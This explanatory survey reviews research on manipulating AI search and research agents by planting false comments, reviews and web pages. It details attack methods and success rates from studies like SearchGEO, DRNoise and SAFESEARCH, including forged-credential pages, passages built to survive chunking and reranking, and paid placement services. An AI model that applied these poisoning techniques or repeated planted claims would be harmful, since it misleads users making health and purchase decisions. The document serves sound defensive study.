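After an early version of the paper drew publicity, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognized that people were already planting content there to influence AI answers, and they changed their moderation practices. This case led Zhang and colleagues to run a follow-up experiment. They collected 460 questions based on real posts in such communities, mostly about substances with little good evidence behind them, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM was exposed to the planted content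 in 99 of the 460 runs and named the compound in 46 (10%).

Adoption given exposure was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment. Most of the drop in overall adoption from 30.7% to 10% therefore came from exposure, which fell from 60.6% to 21.5%. The questions were more varied, so fewer of them led to a page the attacker had altered. One in ten is still a high rate for a made-up compound, given that people ask these questions to decide what to take.

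### Filters that missed the planted text

A common way to filter out planted text before the model reads it is to discard passages with high perplexity, a measure of how hard a passage is for a language model to predict. Some older attacks produce odd, high-perplexity strings because they tune a text word by word until a retriever ranks it highly. But when Zhang and colleagues compared 300 altered snippets with 300 ordinary ones of the same length, the altered snippets were more fluent than what people normally write on these sites, so a perplexity filter would remove honest comments first.

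A designer could reverse the filter and treat unusual fluency as suspicious, but the filter would still make many mistakes. The best of the three detectors would pick out the altered snippet from a random pair about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reversed filter would also penalize honest people who write well.

The researchers then looked for traces of the manipulation in the finished reports. They compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean report on the same question, and found the two more alike than clean reports on different questions in the same cluster. Planting a name changes only a sentence or two of the report. The baseline is fairly lenient, since reports on different questions should differ. Comparing two clean runs of the same question would give a stricter one. In normal use, an agent has no clean report for comparison anyway.

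Refusing all pages from publicly written sites stops the attack on those sites. In Co-STORM, it reduced the number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2 and lowered an automated quality score from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The score mostly reflects how well the model writes, so the small drop may not capture the loss of first-hand experience. Someone asking whether a purifier rattles after a month may find the answer only in a forum. The researchers also calculated that having a language model screen every retrieved page would add 33–61% to the number of model calls, but they did not test how well such screening works.

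### How far the simulation applies

Several features of the experiment favour the attacker. The researchers picked their targets from the agents' own search records, which an outsider can imitate for open-source agents but not for a commercial service. The planted sentence also appeared in the snippet every time a search returned the page. On the live web, a search engine shows only some lines of a long thread and may well leave out a new comment. The comment must also survive moderation long enough for a search engine to index it, and the researchers did not test how often that happens.

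The results are also hard to apply to current products. GPT-4o-mini was already an old model in 2026, and a stronger one might be less likely to include a brand that only one comment mentions. The researchers could not test the attack on OpenAI's or Gemini's research agents because those companies run the searches on their own servers, so a test would have required posting false claims in public. A report counted as manipulated if it contained the invented name, even if it described the brand as doubtful. The experiment shows that one short comment can be enough to get an invented brand into some agents' reports, but the percentages apply only to the three programs tested.

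### Which comments Reddit Answers selects

Reddit Answers first retrieves posts from across the site, then picks individual comments from the discussions beneath them. Goyal and colleagues asked it each of their 10,000 questions three times and collected 14.68 million comments from the threads it retrieved. They could then compare the comments it quoted or listed as sources with those it left out from the same threads.

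Popularity was the strongest predictor of which comments were selected. The typical selected comment scored higher than 91% of its thread, while the typical unselected one was at the 45th percentile. About 92% of selected comments replied directly to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. Selected comments also came earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Only 0.53% of selected comments had a score of zero or less, compared with 5.1% of all comments.

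A planted comment at the bottom of an old thread, with no votes, has almost none of these advantages. A system that selects comments the way Reddit Answers does would probably drop most such comments, unless whoever planted them also arranged upvotes, which usually takes several accounts. In the Cornell Tech simulation, by contrast, the agent received the planted text whenever its page came up. Reddit Answers also favoured longer comments, formal language and external links, and disfavoured accounts of personal experience. Promotional text can easily have the favoured features, which many honest reviews lack. These are correlations, so comments may be both popular and selected because they answer the question well.

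Reddit Answers often failed to retrieve even a highly relevant post. The researchers had written each question from a real Reddit post, so at least one post asked the same thing. Reddit Answers retrieved that post for 35.7% of questions from large communities and 42.6% of those from small ones. It found a post more often if the post had a high score, and less often if the community had many similar posts.

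The three runs of each question took place within hours of each other, but two runs of the same question used exactly the same posts in only 41.8% of cases for large communities and 24.6% for small ones. The answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of the large-community pairs that used the same posts, but in only one of 8,657 pairs that used different posts. Almost all the variation in the answers therefore came from differences in which posts were retrieved.

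Whether an agent finds a planted item is a matter of chance, even when the question stays the same. One user may get an answer that includes the planted claim, while another who asks an hour later may not. An experimenter who asks each question only once can't tell a page that the system never finds from one that it finds in a third of runs.

### Losses between retrieval and reading

Many RAG systems split documents into short passages called chunks before searching them. A fast retriever picks the chunks that seem closest in content to the question. A slower model, the reranker, then reads each of these together with the question and keeps the few that answer it best. Earlier research on planted documents often left out chunking and reranking. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) included both and repeated three published attacks on three standard sets of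 questions, with six different language models.

The three attacks produced the attacker's answer in 84–96% of cases without chunking and reranking, and in 12–37% with both. The attacks had been tuned to make the whole document resemble the question, and chunking weakened that resemblance. To measure the loss, the researchers divided the similarity between the question and the best chunk by the similarity between the question and the whole document. A ratio near 1 means some chunk keeps nearly all of the resemblance. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio for the three attacks was between 0.30 and 0.34, and a chunk generally needed about 0.70 to get past the reranker.

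Chunking and reranking stop attacks that ignore them, but they are a weak defence against an attacker who plans for them. Nie and colleagues designed an attack in which every passage makes sense alone and answers the question directly, and it succeeded in 89–96% of cases in the full pipeline. In these tests the attacker could insert several documents straight into the collection, so the percentages don't measure how often a single item would succeed or how hard it is to get a page indexed.

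An ordinary review or forum comment is short, self-contained and to the point, so it may lose less than a long machine-tuned document when it is split into chunks, although the researchers didn't test this. OmniThink, which splits pages into chunks and keeps only the three most relevant for each part of its report, provides some indirect evidence. It had the lowest adoption rate in the Cornell Tech experiment, but with full threads it still repeated the planted claim in 29.7% of exposed runs.

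### Invented topics on the live web

The live experiments by Liu and colleagues include steps that the simulations leave out, such as indexing and moderation. The researchers invented a concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, supposedly a way to reduce bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks, and published one article about it on each of nine public platforms. Within seven days, eight of the ten AI-search services had cited at least one of the articles. The other two topics, an invented keyboard and an opinion piece on whether AI will replace junior programmers, each appeared on only three services.

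Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article, and 7.5% repeated one of its distinctive phrases. Someone who asked on a random day that week would usually have seen neither. The higher rates in the first section exclude the days before a service first cited an article.

Planted posts also worked for topics other than the fuel-tank concept. The researchers tried ten more invented topics, with three posts each, and nine of them reached between three and eight services. Across all ten, 28.8% of answers repeated a planted phrase. The nine included a smart door latch and a toy, so invented products can get through too. The tenth, a scented storage box, reached no services, apparently because they misread its name and searched for something else. None of the ten topics had any honest coverage for the posts to compete with.

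The choice of site made a large difference. In five further tests, the researchers wrote matched pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations and put one on a site that AI-search services often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. The best result for a rarely cited site took 20 posts, and a self-hosted WordPress blog had no citations after a week even with 40 posts. Germain's hot-dog ranking, however, succeeded from a personal website. That site already existed, which may have helped, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

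Some often-cited sites are hard to post on. The researchers tried 22 publishing platforms with new accounts and found low or moderate barriers to both registering and posting on 15 of them. Reddit was among the harder ones because many of its communities require a record of well-received contributions and readily delete posts. This difficulty matters for the Cornell Tech results because Reddit was the main source of editable pages there.

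Publishing more articles brought more citations, but fewer per article. One article on the Chinese portal Sohu drew 24 citations across the ten services, while 20 articles about a different invented topic drew 128, or about six each. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited the fuel-tank concept after one day, whereas ChatGPT took three to five days. The researchers deleted all their articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing them on day 15.

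Companies already sell services that place content where AI agents will read it. For $14, one vendor took 28 minutes to publish 13 posts about a fictitious imaging technique. Within another hour, the chatbot Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up terms. This was a single purchase, and nobody else had written about the subject, so it is weak evidence of how well such services work for real products.

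### Google's spam policy

Search companies can reduce agents' exposure to planted pages by demoting or removing them. Google now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" in its definition of spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to May 15, 2026, and describes it as a clarification that adds no new rules. According to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into its AI answers.

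If Google demotes a page in its main index, the page should also become harder to find for outside agents that search through Google, as the three Cornell Tech agents did. The demotion doesn't affect services that use other search systems. The policy also works only if Google detects the manipulation, which is easier when a website is full of mass-produced rankings than when someone plants one sentence in a long discussion. Google can hardly penalize all of Reddit for one planted comment, so for now removing it is mainly up to the moderators of the community where it was posted.

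## How a language model weighs documents and reviews it reads together

Once a search has returned the planted page, most systems place it in the model's prompt along with the other sources. A typical prompt contains the question, then "Document 1" and its text, then "Document 2" and so on. The model writes its answer from the whole prompt, combining the sources according to whatever it learned in training about responding to such text.

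### No built-in limit on one source

When a formula such as the mean of star ratings combines the reviews, a designer can calculate in advance how far one planted review could move the result. When a language model reads everything together, the weight of one document can depend on its own wording and on every other document in the prompt. Suppose an agent recommends purifier A in 90% of runs after reading ten reviews. Nothing in the design prevents one more review from lowering that to zero, and the same would be true if the agent had read a hundred.

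One review may still have little effect in practice. Only experiments can measure that effect, and they can't establish an upper limit on it. Testing 500 planted texts shows the largest effect among those 500, but an attacker may write another that works better.

An ordinary planted review changes only the set of sources S, but a prompt injection can replace the rule f itself. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a shopping assistant that has no tools and only summarizes customer reviews. Instructions inside one review could still make it promote a product or discredit a competitor. A program that averages star ratings is immune to this because it never processes the text.

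### The GroupQA experiments

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested how models respond to groups of documents that disagree. The test set, GroupQA, has 1,635 yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents. Naphade turned each question into two opposite statements, searched Google for both, and kept the question only if each side had at least one supporting document. On average, each question had 4.5 documents supporting "yes" and 4.7 supporting "no". The models received the most relevant paragraph of each document without its web address or date.

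| Model | Agrees with majority of documents | Flips, distinct documents | Flips, paraphrases | Flip threshold, distinct | Flip threshold, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 73% | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 68% | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

When the prompt included all the documents, the four main models agreed with the majority of the documents in 68–73% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of this agreement probably reflects the answers the models gave without the documents, since adding the documents changed only 10–22% of those answers.

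The flip columns come from a test on 200 questions. Naphade gave each model up to ten documents that all opposed its initial answer, and recorded whether the answer changed. The documents either came from different sources or were paraphrases of a single document. The paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models.

The flip threshold is the average number of documents it took to change an answer, counting only the cases in which the answer changed. Llama's threshold of 1.27 therefore leaves out the 37% of cases in which distinct documents never changed its answer. Since every flip takes at least one document, an average of 1.27 means that at least 73% of Llama's flips took exactly one. If the 1.27 and the 37% come from the same set of cases, one document was enough in at least 46% of all cases for Llama, and the same calculation gives at least 32% for DeepSeek.

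Those single documents competed only with what the model had learned in training. When Naphade started with one document on each side, the models needed more additional evidence to change their answers and did so less often. The flip rates therefore apply better to a topic with almost no other coverage than to a product with ten honest reviews.

The comparison between paraphrases and distinct documents doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. For Llama, distinct documents worked better when there were only one or two, and paraphrases worked better after that. A single document can't repeat anything, so the gap at one document must have another cause, such as the rewording. The web searches also found fewer than five documents per side on average, while a model can generate as many paraphrases as the test needs. If some questions ran out of distinct documents, part of the difference comes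 from the amount of text rather than repetition.

The order of the documents had a small effect. Naphade gave the models one document supporting their initial answer and one opposing it, then swapped the order. All the models were more likely to keep their initial answer when the supporting document came first, and for Llama the difference was 3.5%. That could change the answer in a close case, but it is small compared with the effect of adding a document.

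Naphade also asked Llama which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama named the right one on only 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine documents. When several documents have nearly the same effect, which one has the largest is partly chance, so the score may slightly understate Llama's ability. Even so, asking an agent which source persuaded it is a poor way to find a planted page. Rerunning the question without each source is more reliable, but requires one extra run per source.

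The paper also reports that larger models change their beliefs less, but the evidence is weak. It gives Llama's average shift in probability as 0.0074, which is almost exactly the change in its average probability of "yes", from 0.681 to 0.688. Shifts in opposite directions may therefore have cancelled out in the average. The paper's trend line across ten models predicts a shift of about 0.12 for a model of Llama's size.

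All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. Step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the models' beliefs, but this result is especially doubtful for newer models because Naphade asked for the reasoning after the model had answered, and many current models reason first.

### Repetition and the division of text

Repeating a claim can also outweigh the standing of its source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, product or place. Each table named an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social-media users.

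The researchers then showed the social-media table twice, and all 13 models switched to favouring it over the government's. The shift averaged 34 points when the two copies came from different users and 30 points when both came from the same user. It was only 6 points when two users' names appeared above a single copy, so repeating the text mattered far more than adding a second name. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their preference for the government's table. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the repetition effect by up to 79%. The models had to answer without reasoning, which may have made them rely more on cues such as repetition.

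One planted page can gain influence in a similar way if the system divides it into pieces. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, as either a single record or four records of 40 words. Across four small open models, splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10–33 percentage points. Merging records from four separate sources into one lowered the probability by 9–32 points.

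Chunking made some planted documents harder to retrieve in the tests by Nie and colleagues, but it could help a planted page at the reading stage. If several of the page's chunks reach the model, the page may carry more weight than an honest page that contributes only one. A designer can reduce this advantage by rejoining each page's chunks into one record before the model sees them. The effect is less predictable for products. In a further test with 48 pairs of fictional products, Liu, Zhou and Wang found that dividing the text sometimes shifted a model's choice the other way.

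### Tests on models from late 2026

The strongest current models can avoid counting the same evidence twice, at least when the prompt explains how the sources are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four commercial models 2,976 invented cases, each about a hidden fact that was either true or false. Two sources each reported on the fact three times, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how closely a source's reports depended on each other, from independent errors to exact copies. The prompt stated all these numbers, so a program could calculate the one correct probability for each case.

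Three matching reports from one source should count as three reports if their errors are independent and as one if they are copies. At one intermediate level of dependence, the correct weight is 1.702 reports. Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them 1.702.

Two smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning turned off, gave three copies a weight of 2.91 instead of 1. If the fact starts at a 50% probability and each of the two sources' reports of "true" appears in three copies, the correct probability is 78%. Haiku's weight corresponds to about 97%. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, tended to give the reports too little weight and so stay near the starting probability. Both models that did well had reasoning turned on, so the test can't separate the benefit of reasoning from that of a stronger model.

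Shao and colleagues also told the models to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but when the errors were independent, it made Opus, Sol and Haiku less accurate because they discarded useful evidence. Designers should test whether such an instruction improves their model's answers before adding it to a prompt.

Web pages seldom state where their claims came from, let alone how much they depend on one another. A model that does the arithmetic perfectly may still count five articles based on one press release as five independent sources. Even when the connection is visible, a model may not take it into account. Shao and colleagues cite *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) as showing that a model can recognize cues about a report's origin or reliability without using them in its decision.

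Models also use cues that an attacker can supply. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on conflicts between written summaries, figures and the output of external tools. The models followed more recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about reliability. A planted page is often newer than the honest pages on the same subject, so this tendency could give it more influence.

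### Conflicts that the answer leaves out

A user could discount a doubtful claim if the agent mentioned that its sources disagreed. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether models mention such disagreement by inserting two contradictory sentences into collections of news articles. One sentence might name John Delcroft as a band's original singer, and the other John Ashwren. With about 1,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 gave one name and left out the other in all 2,400 cases. With about 25,000 words, it did so in 2,385 of 2,400.

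The prompt asked for only the full name, and the model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so this was a hard test of whether it would mention conflicts. In a smaller set of runs without that restriction, models mentioned more of the contradictions but still left out most of them. In GroupQA, models detected a conflict over 89.8% of the time when tested for this directly. A model may therefore be able to detect a disagreement but leave it out of an ordinary answer.

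Longer answers have the same problem. *ConflictScore* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B to write three-paragraph reports from passages that contradicted each other. Even when given detailed instructions to attribute claims and point out conflicts, the models often committed to one side. If the planted page supports that side, the user may never learn that an honest source contradicted it.

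### From star ratings to a written summary

Reviews usually come with star ratings, so a program can average the ratings and show how many there are. Writing a summary involves several more choices, and each can increase or reduce one review's influence.

The first choice is which reviews to read. Suppose a shop has 1,000 reviews of purifier A, one of them planted, and the model reads ten at random. The planted review has only a 1% chance of being selected, but if selected it makes up a tenth of what the model reads. Its average share is still 0.1%, as in the full collection, but a few users get a summary based on a sample in which its share is a hundred times larger. Selecting reviews by relevance removes the protection of that low chance. If a user asks about ozone and only the planted review mentions it, a search will probably return that review every time.

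Checking a summary against the retrieved reviews won't reveal this problem. *OpinioRAG* (2025), for example, scores whether each point in a summary matches the predominant sentiment in those reviews. A complaint can pass that check even if the retrieved reviews don't represent the rest.

The next step is to identify what each review praises or criticizes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) did this explicitly for film reviews. A language model converted each review into pairs of an aspect and an opinion, such as "pacing, negative". A separate procedure then looked for the set of opinions that differed least overall from those of the individual critics, and a language model wrote the result as prose. If the procedure simply adds up the differences, the best fit on each aspect is the median opinion, so the limits on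 medians apply at that stage.

Most systems rely on the model that writes the summary to combine the opinions in its sources as well. Aghaebe and colleagues found that GPT-5 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model handled disagreement reasonably well this way, while smaller or differently trained models did much worse. Results were more consistent when a separate procedure combined the opinions before the model wrote the summary.

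Sorting opinions by aspect can also make one review look more important than it is. If ten owners of purifier A write about noise and filter costs, and a planted review complains of ozone, a system that reports the share of negative opinions on each aspect would show 100% for ozone on the basis of that one review. Reporting that one reviewer in eleven mentioned ozone avoids the distortion.

Written summaries often replace such counts with vague words. "Some users report a smell of ozone" could describe 2 reviewers out of 11 or 400 out of 1,000, and a model might wrongly write it when only one reviewer mentioned the smell. *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* (2021) found that an earlier summarizer had trouble using phrases such as "some users" and "a few customers" accurately, particularly for complaints that few people had made. A program can avoid the problem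 by counting the reviews and inserting the number.

### Whether summaries keep the proportions

*Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023) proposes counting how many source reviews agree with each statement in a summary. By this measure, human-written summaries were only slightly more representative than randomly chosen extracts. They are therefore a poor standard for judging whether a model gives one review too much space.

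Other measures count opinions instead of reviewers. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) asked people to compare the share of unique positive opinions that a summary mentioned with the share of unique negative ones. This measure rewards complete coverage, but it can favour a planted review. For example, nine owners might say only that a purifier is quiet, while a planted tenth review lists five different faults. A summary that includes the one positive opinion and all five negative ones is perfectly balanced by this measure, even though nine of the ten reviewers were satisfied. *Less Is More?* (2025) instead asked people to choose the summary whose balance of positive and negative opinions was closest to that of the original reviews.

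A model can summarize opposing opinions more proportionally if it counts them first. In one condition of *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025), the model counted the items on each side and then wrote a summary that reflected the count. The items were political tweets or sets of eight Amazon reviews, split evenly or six to two. Counting first generally helped, especially with larger models and step-by-step reasoning, but Llama 3.1 8B often did worse. The tests used GPT-4o and other models of that generation. Counting first also produces a number that a program can check against the reviews' star ratings.

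Models can misrepresent even a single review. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four older, mostly small models by having them summarize 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews one at a time. The summary's overall sentiment differed from the review's in 14.5–16% of cases for three of the models and 34.5% for the fourth. The most common change was from positive to neutral. In 5–8% of cases the summary also matched the beginning of the review noticeably better than the middle, so where a claim appears in a review may have some effect.

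These studies use reviews as people wrote them, so they don't measure how far one false review moves a summary. An experimenter could measure that by summarizing a fixed set of reviews many times, replacing one with a planted review, and repeating the process. Comparing the two groups of summaries would separate the effect of the planted review from the model's ordinary variation. Running the same test with an honest but unusual review would show whether the summarizer leaves out every lone complaint.

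### Telling fake reviews from real ones

If a model could recognize fake reviews, it could remove them before writing the summary. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could recognize them, using 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers told o1 to imitate the length, tone and spelling mistakes of real reviews. The 288 participants, all adults in the UK, judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about the same as guessing. They were more suspicious of positive reviews and particularly likely to accept fake negative ones, which would help someone trying to damage a competitor.

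Seven leading models from early 2025 scored between 35.6% and 50% on the same reviews, with an average confidence of about 86%. Most models classified nearly every review as real. Grok-3 did so for all of them, and o1 caught only 1.3% of the fakes it had written itself.

Filtering with these judgments would not have helped. People rejected 35.8% of the fake reviews but also 34.2% of the real ones, so removing everything they rejected would leave the proportion of fakes almost unchanged. On average, the models rejected about 9% of the fakes and 17% of the real reviews. If 10 of 100 reviews were fake, removing reviews at those rates would raise the proportion of fakes to about 11%.

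The sample was small, all the fakes came from one model, and newer models may be better at spotting them. The study also took "fake" to mean "written by AI". A competitor can write a false review by hand, and an honest customer can use AI to tidy up a true one, so even a perfect detector of AI writing would miss some false reviews and flag some true ones. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase. An agent can't get that proof from a review's wording, so the site has to provide it.

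## Experiments that plant one false page among true ones

An agent that can't recognize a planted page from its wording might still catch it by comparing it with other sources. Five research teams tested how well agents do this, in papers from 2026. Each team measured a false page's influence by running search agents on a set of questions with the ordinary sources, and again with the false page added or swapped in. None of the teams tailored the false text to the agent they were testing, so an attacker who did might influence the agent more.

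### False answers that true pages contradict

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to write four artificial webs with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The laws, companies and people in them don't exist, so a model can't answer questions about them from memory. The researchers also dropped every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions. Each search returned ten titles with short excerpts, and the agent chose which articles to open. In the attack runs, a false article was the top result of the agent's first search.

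One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The planted article put the fine at $8.7 million, cited a study that doesn't exist and called $2.5 million a common misconception.

GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly without a planted article and 18.2% with one. Accuracy fell from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, from 39.0% to 8.4% for o1 and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o. o4-mini and o1-mini got almost everything wrong in both conditions, so their results can't be used to measure the planted article's effect. When people answered 50 of the questions with the same search tool, their accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. The true articles therefore contained enough evidence to reject the false one.

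The agents didn't investigate further when sources conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the planted article and 6.61 with it. The agents also remained confident when they were wrong. On the question about the fine, GPT-4o searched once, opened the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes opened five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

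The true documents in *DRNoise* (2026) are harder to use because none of them states the answer. One task is to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine vendor lists, certificate dates and delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier, while a planted trade review directly names the wrong one. *DRNoise* has 100 such tasks, with an average of 16.5 true records per task mixed into a larger collection of unrelated documents. Each search returns five documents, and the search engine's ranking determines where the planted one appears.

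Four of the five models solved 82–96% of the tasks without the planted document. Adding it lowered their accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. Most of the new errors repeated the planted answer. Of the tasks each model had solved without the document, Gemini 3.5 Flash now gave the planted answer on 72.6% and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 98.1%, with the other two models in between. The fifth model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 13% of the tasks even without the planted document.

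GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every run, but it stopped looking sooner. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks for which it found a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16. A simple case of the mathematical model in *DRNoise* shows why stopping matters so much. Suppose the agent needs m more searches to disprove the planted answer, and before each one there is a probability s that it stops and accepts that answer. Then

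P(adoption) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 20% and m is 5, the agent adopts the planted answer 67% of the time, even though it would always reject that answer if it finished the search. Real agents can do worse, because a search may find nothing useful and an agent may ignore a contradiction it finds. In two of the three runs the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the planted answer after receiving records that disproved it.

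The form of the true evidence also made a large difference. In a baseline run, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on 84.0% of the tasks it had solved without the planted document. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, the rate fell to 35.8%. When they put all the original records into the prompt with the planted document, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on only 8 of 100 tasks. It could usually work out the answer from the records, but in ordinary runs it often stopped before it had collected them.

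### Products and findings that no true page mentions

True pages can't contradict a claim about an invented product because they don't mention it. They can only recommend something else. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with a test called SearchGEO. They collected real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer software, such as which supplements to take for type 2 diabetes. They then replaced some of the ten results for each question with pages that promoted an invented brand. They counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the brand, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional".

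Each of 13 models went through 308 cases, 44 without an attack and 264 with one. The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, although 264 trials can't prove that Claude Sonnet 4.6's true rate is zero. These figures combine four attacks that used one page with two that used three. The one-page attacks alone succeeded in 12.5% of trials for Gemini 3 Flash. The most effective single page had forged credentials, such as a review in a fake medical journal. It succeeded in 14.2% of trials on average and 27.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The other one-page attacks hid text in the page's code or put the claim only in the search excerpt, and each averaged below 3%.

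In 9.6% of the cases where the forged-credentials page failed to get a recommendation, a separate model judged that the answer had still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write long reports. The researchers' program, MisKnow-Agent, invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and wrote documents to support it. For a chemistry question, it made up a software feature, a benchmark in which the feature performed well, and a survey in which 92% of research groups had adopted it. Some of the false conclusions contradict established facts, while others, like the chemistry one, describe things that don't exist. The researchers put the documents where the agents would search, alongside ordinary web results. They counted an attack as successful only when the agent endorsed the false conclusion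 as its own in the report.

The researchers ran two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. No report endorsed a false conclusion without a planted document, which is unsurprising because an agent is unlikely to invent the same software feature on its own. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports did. More documents raised the average only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three. In SearchGEO, by contrast, the attack's success rate against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% with one page to 77% with three when the pages appeared to come from different sources. Three copies of the same page did no better than one.

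Google's Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one planted document and 54% when given three. The researchers couldn't insert anything into its web search, so they supplied the documents as local files. These figures don't measure how often Gemini would have found such a page.

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of harms: false claims, advertising, bias, dangerous advice and prompt injection. They placed one unreliable website after the five real results of the agent's first search. GPT-4.1-mini produced the intended harm in 90.5% of trials when a program ran a single search with the user's exact question. The rate was 77.8% when the model chose its own searches and 57.4% when it worked inside a deep-research agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the intended harm in 4.6% of trials when it chose its own searches. False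 claims were the hardest type of harm to resist. GPT-5 resisted every prompt injection when it chose its own searches.

The researchers kept a test case only if the unreliable website had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. Their rates therefore apply to pages that had misled a model at least once, and an average planted page would probably succeed less often.

| Experiment | True sources available | Where the false page appears | Models | What counts | Result with one false page |
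|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | Nine other results in the first search, and further searches | First | 6 | Correct answers | GPT-5 falls from 65.1% to 18.2% |
| *DRNoise* | 16.5 records per task, none stating the answer | Wherever the search engine ranks it | 5 | Planted answer on tasks solved without it | 72.6–98.1% for the four stronger models |
| Chen and colleagues | Nine other results in the first search, and further searches | First | 13 | Recommendation of an invented brand | Forged credentials: 14.2% on average, 0–27.3% by model |
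| Zhu and colleagues | Up to ten results per search | In the material the agent searches | 3, in two agents, plus Gemini Deep Research | Endorsement of the false conclusion | 54.7% on average; Gemini 27% |
| Dong and colleagues | Five results in the first search, and further searches in some agents | Last | 17 | The intended harm | From 4.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 90.5% (GPT-4.1-mini) |

### Altered search results

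Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, had a model rewrite the search results so that a wrong answer fitted naturally into the text, rather than adding a false page. On 418 factual questions, 14 models repeated a plausible wrong answer in 68.0% of the runs in which it appeared. The agents may have had few or no unaltered results to compare the wrong answer with, so this figure describes the effect of an unreliable search tool better than that of a single planted source.

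The same study includes the newest models in this group of papers. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the wrong answer about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still adopted the wrong answer in 33.3–40.0% of cases.

None of the six papers tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models that did best in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. They stated each report's reliability in the prompt, so their result doesn't show how these models would treat a false page in a real search.

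### Why the figures differ so much

The results vary partly because the teams counted differently. Shah and Ozgur measured accuracy, so any wrong answer lowers their figure, whether or not it came from the planted article. *DRNoise* leaves out tasks that a model couldn't solve in the first place. The overall rates from Chen and colleagues include hidden-text attacks that almost every model ignored.

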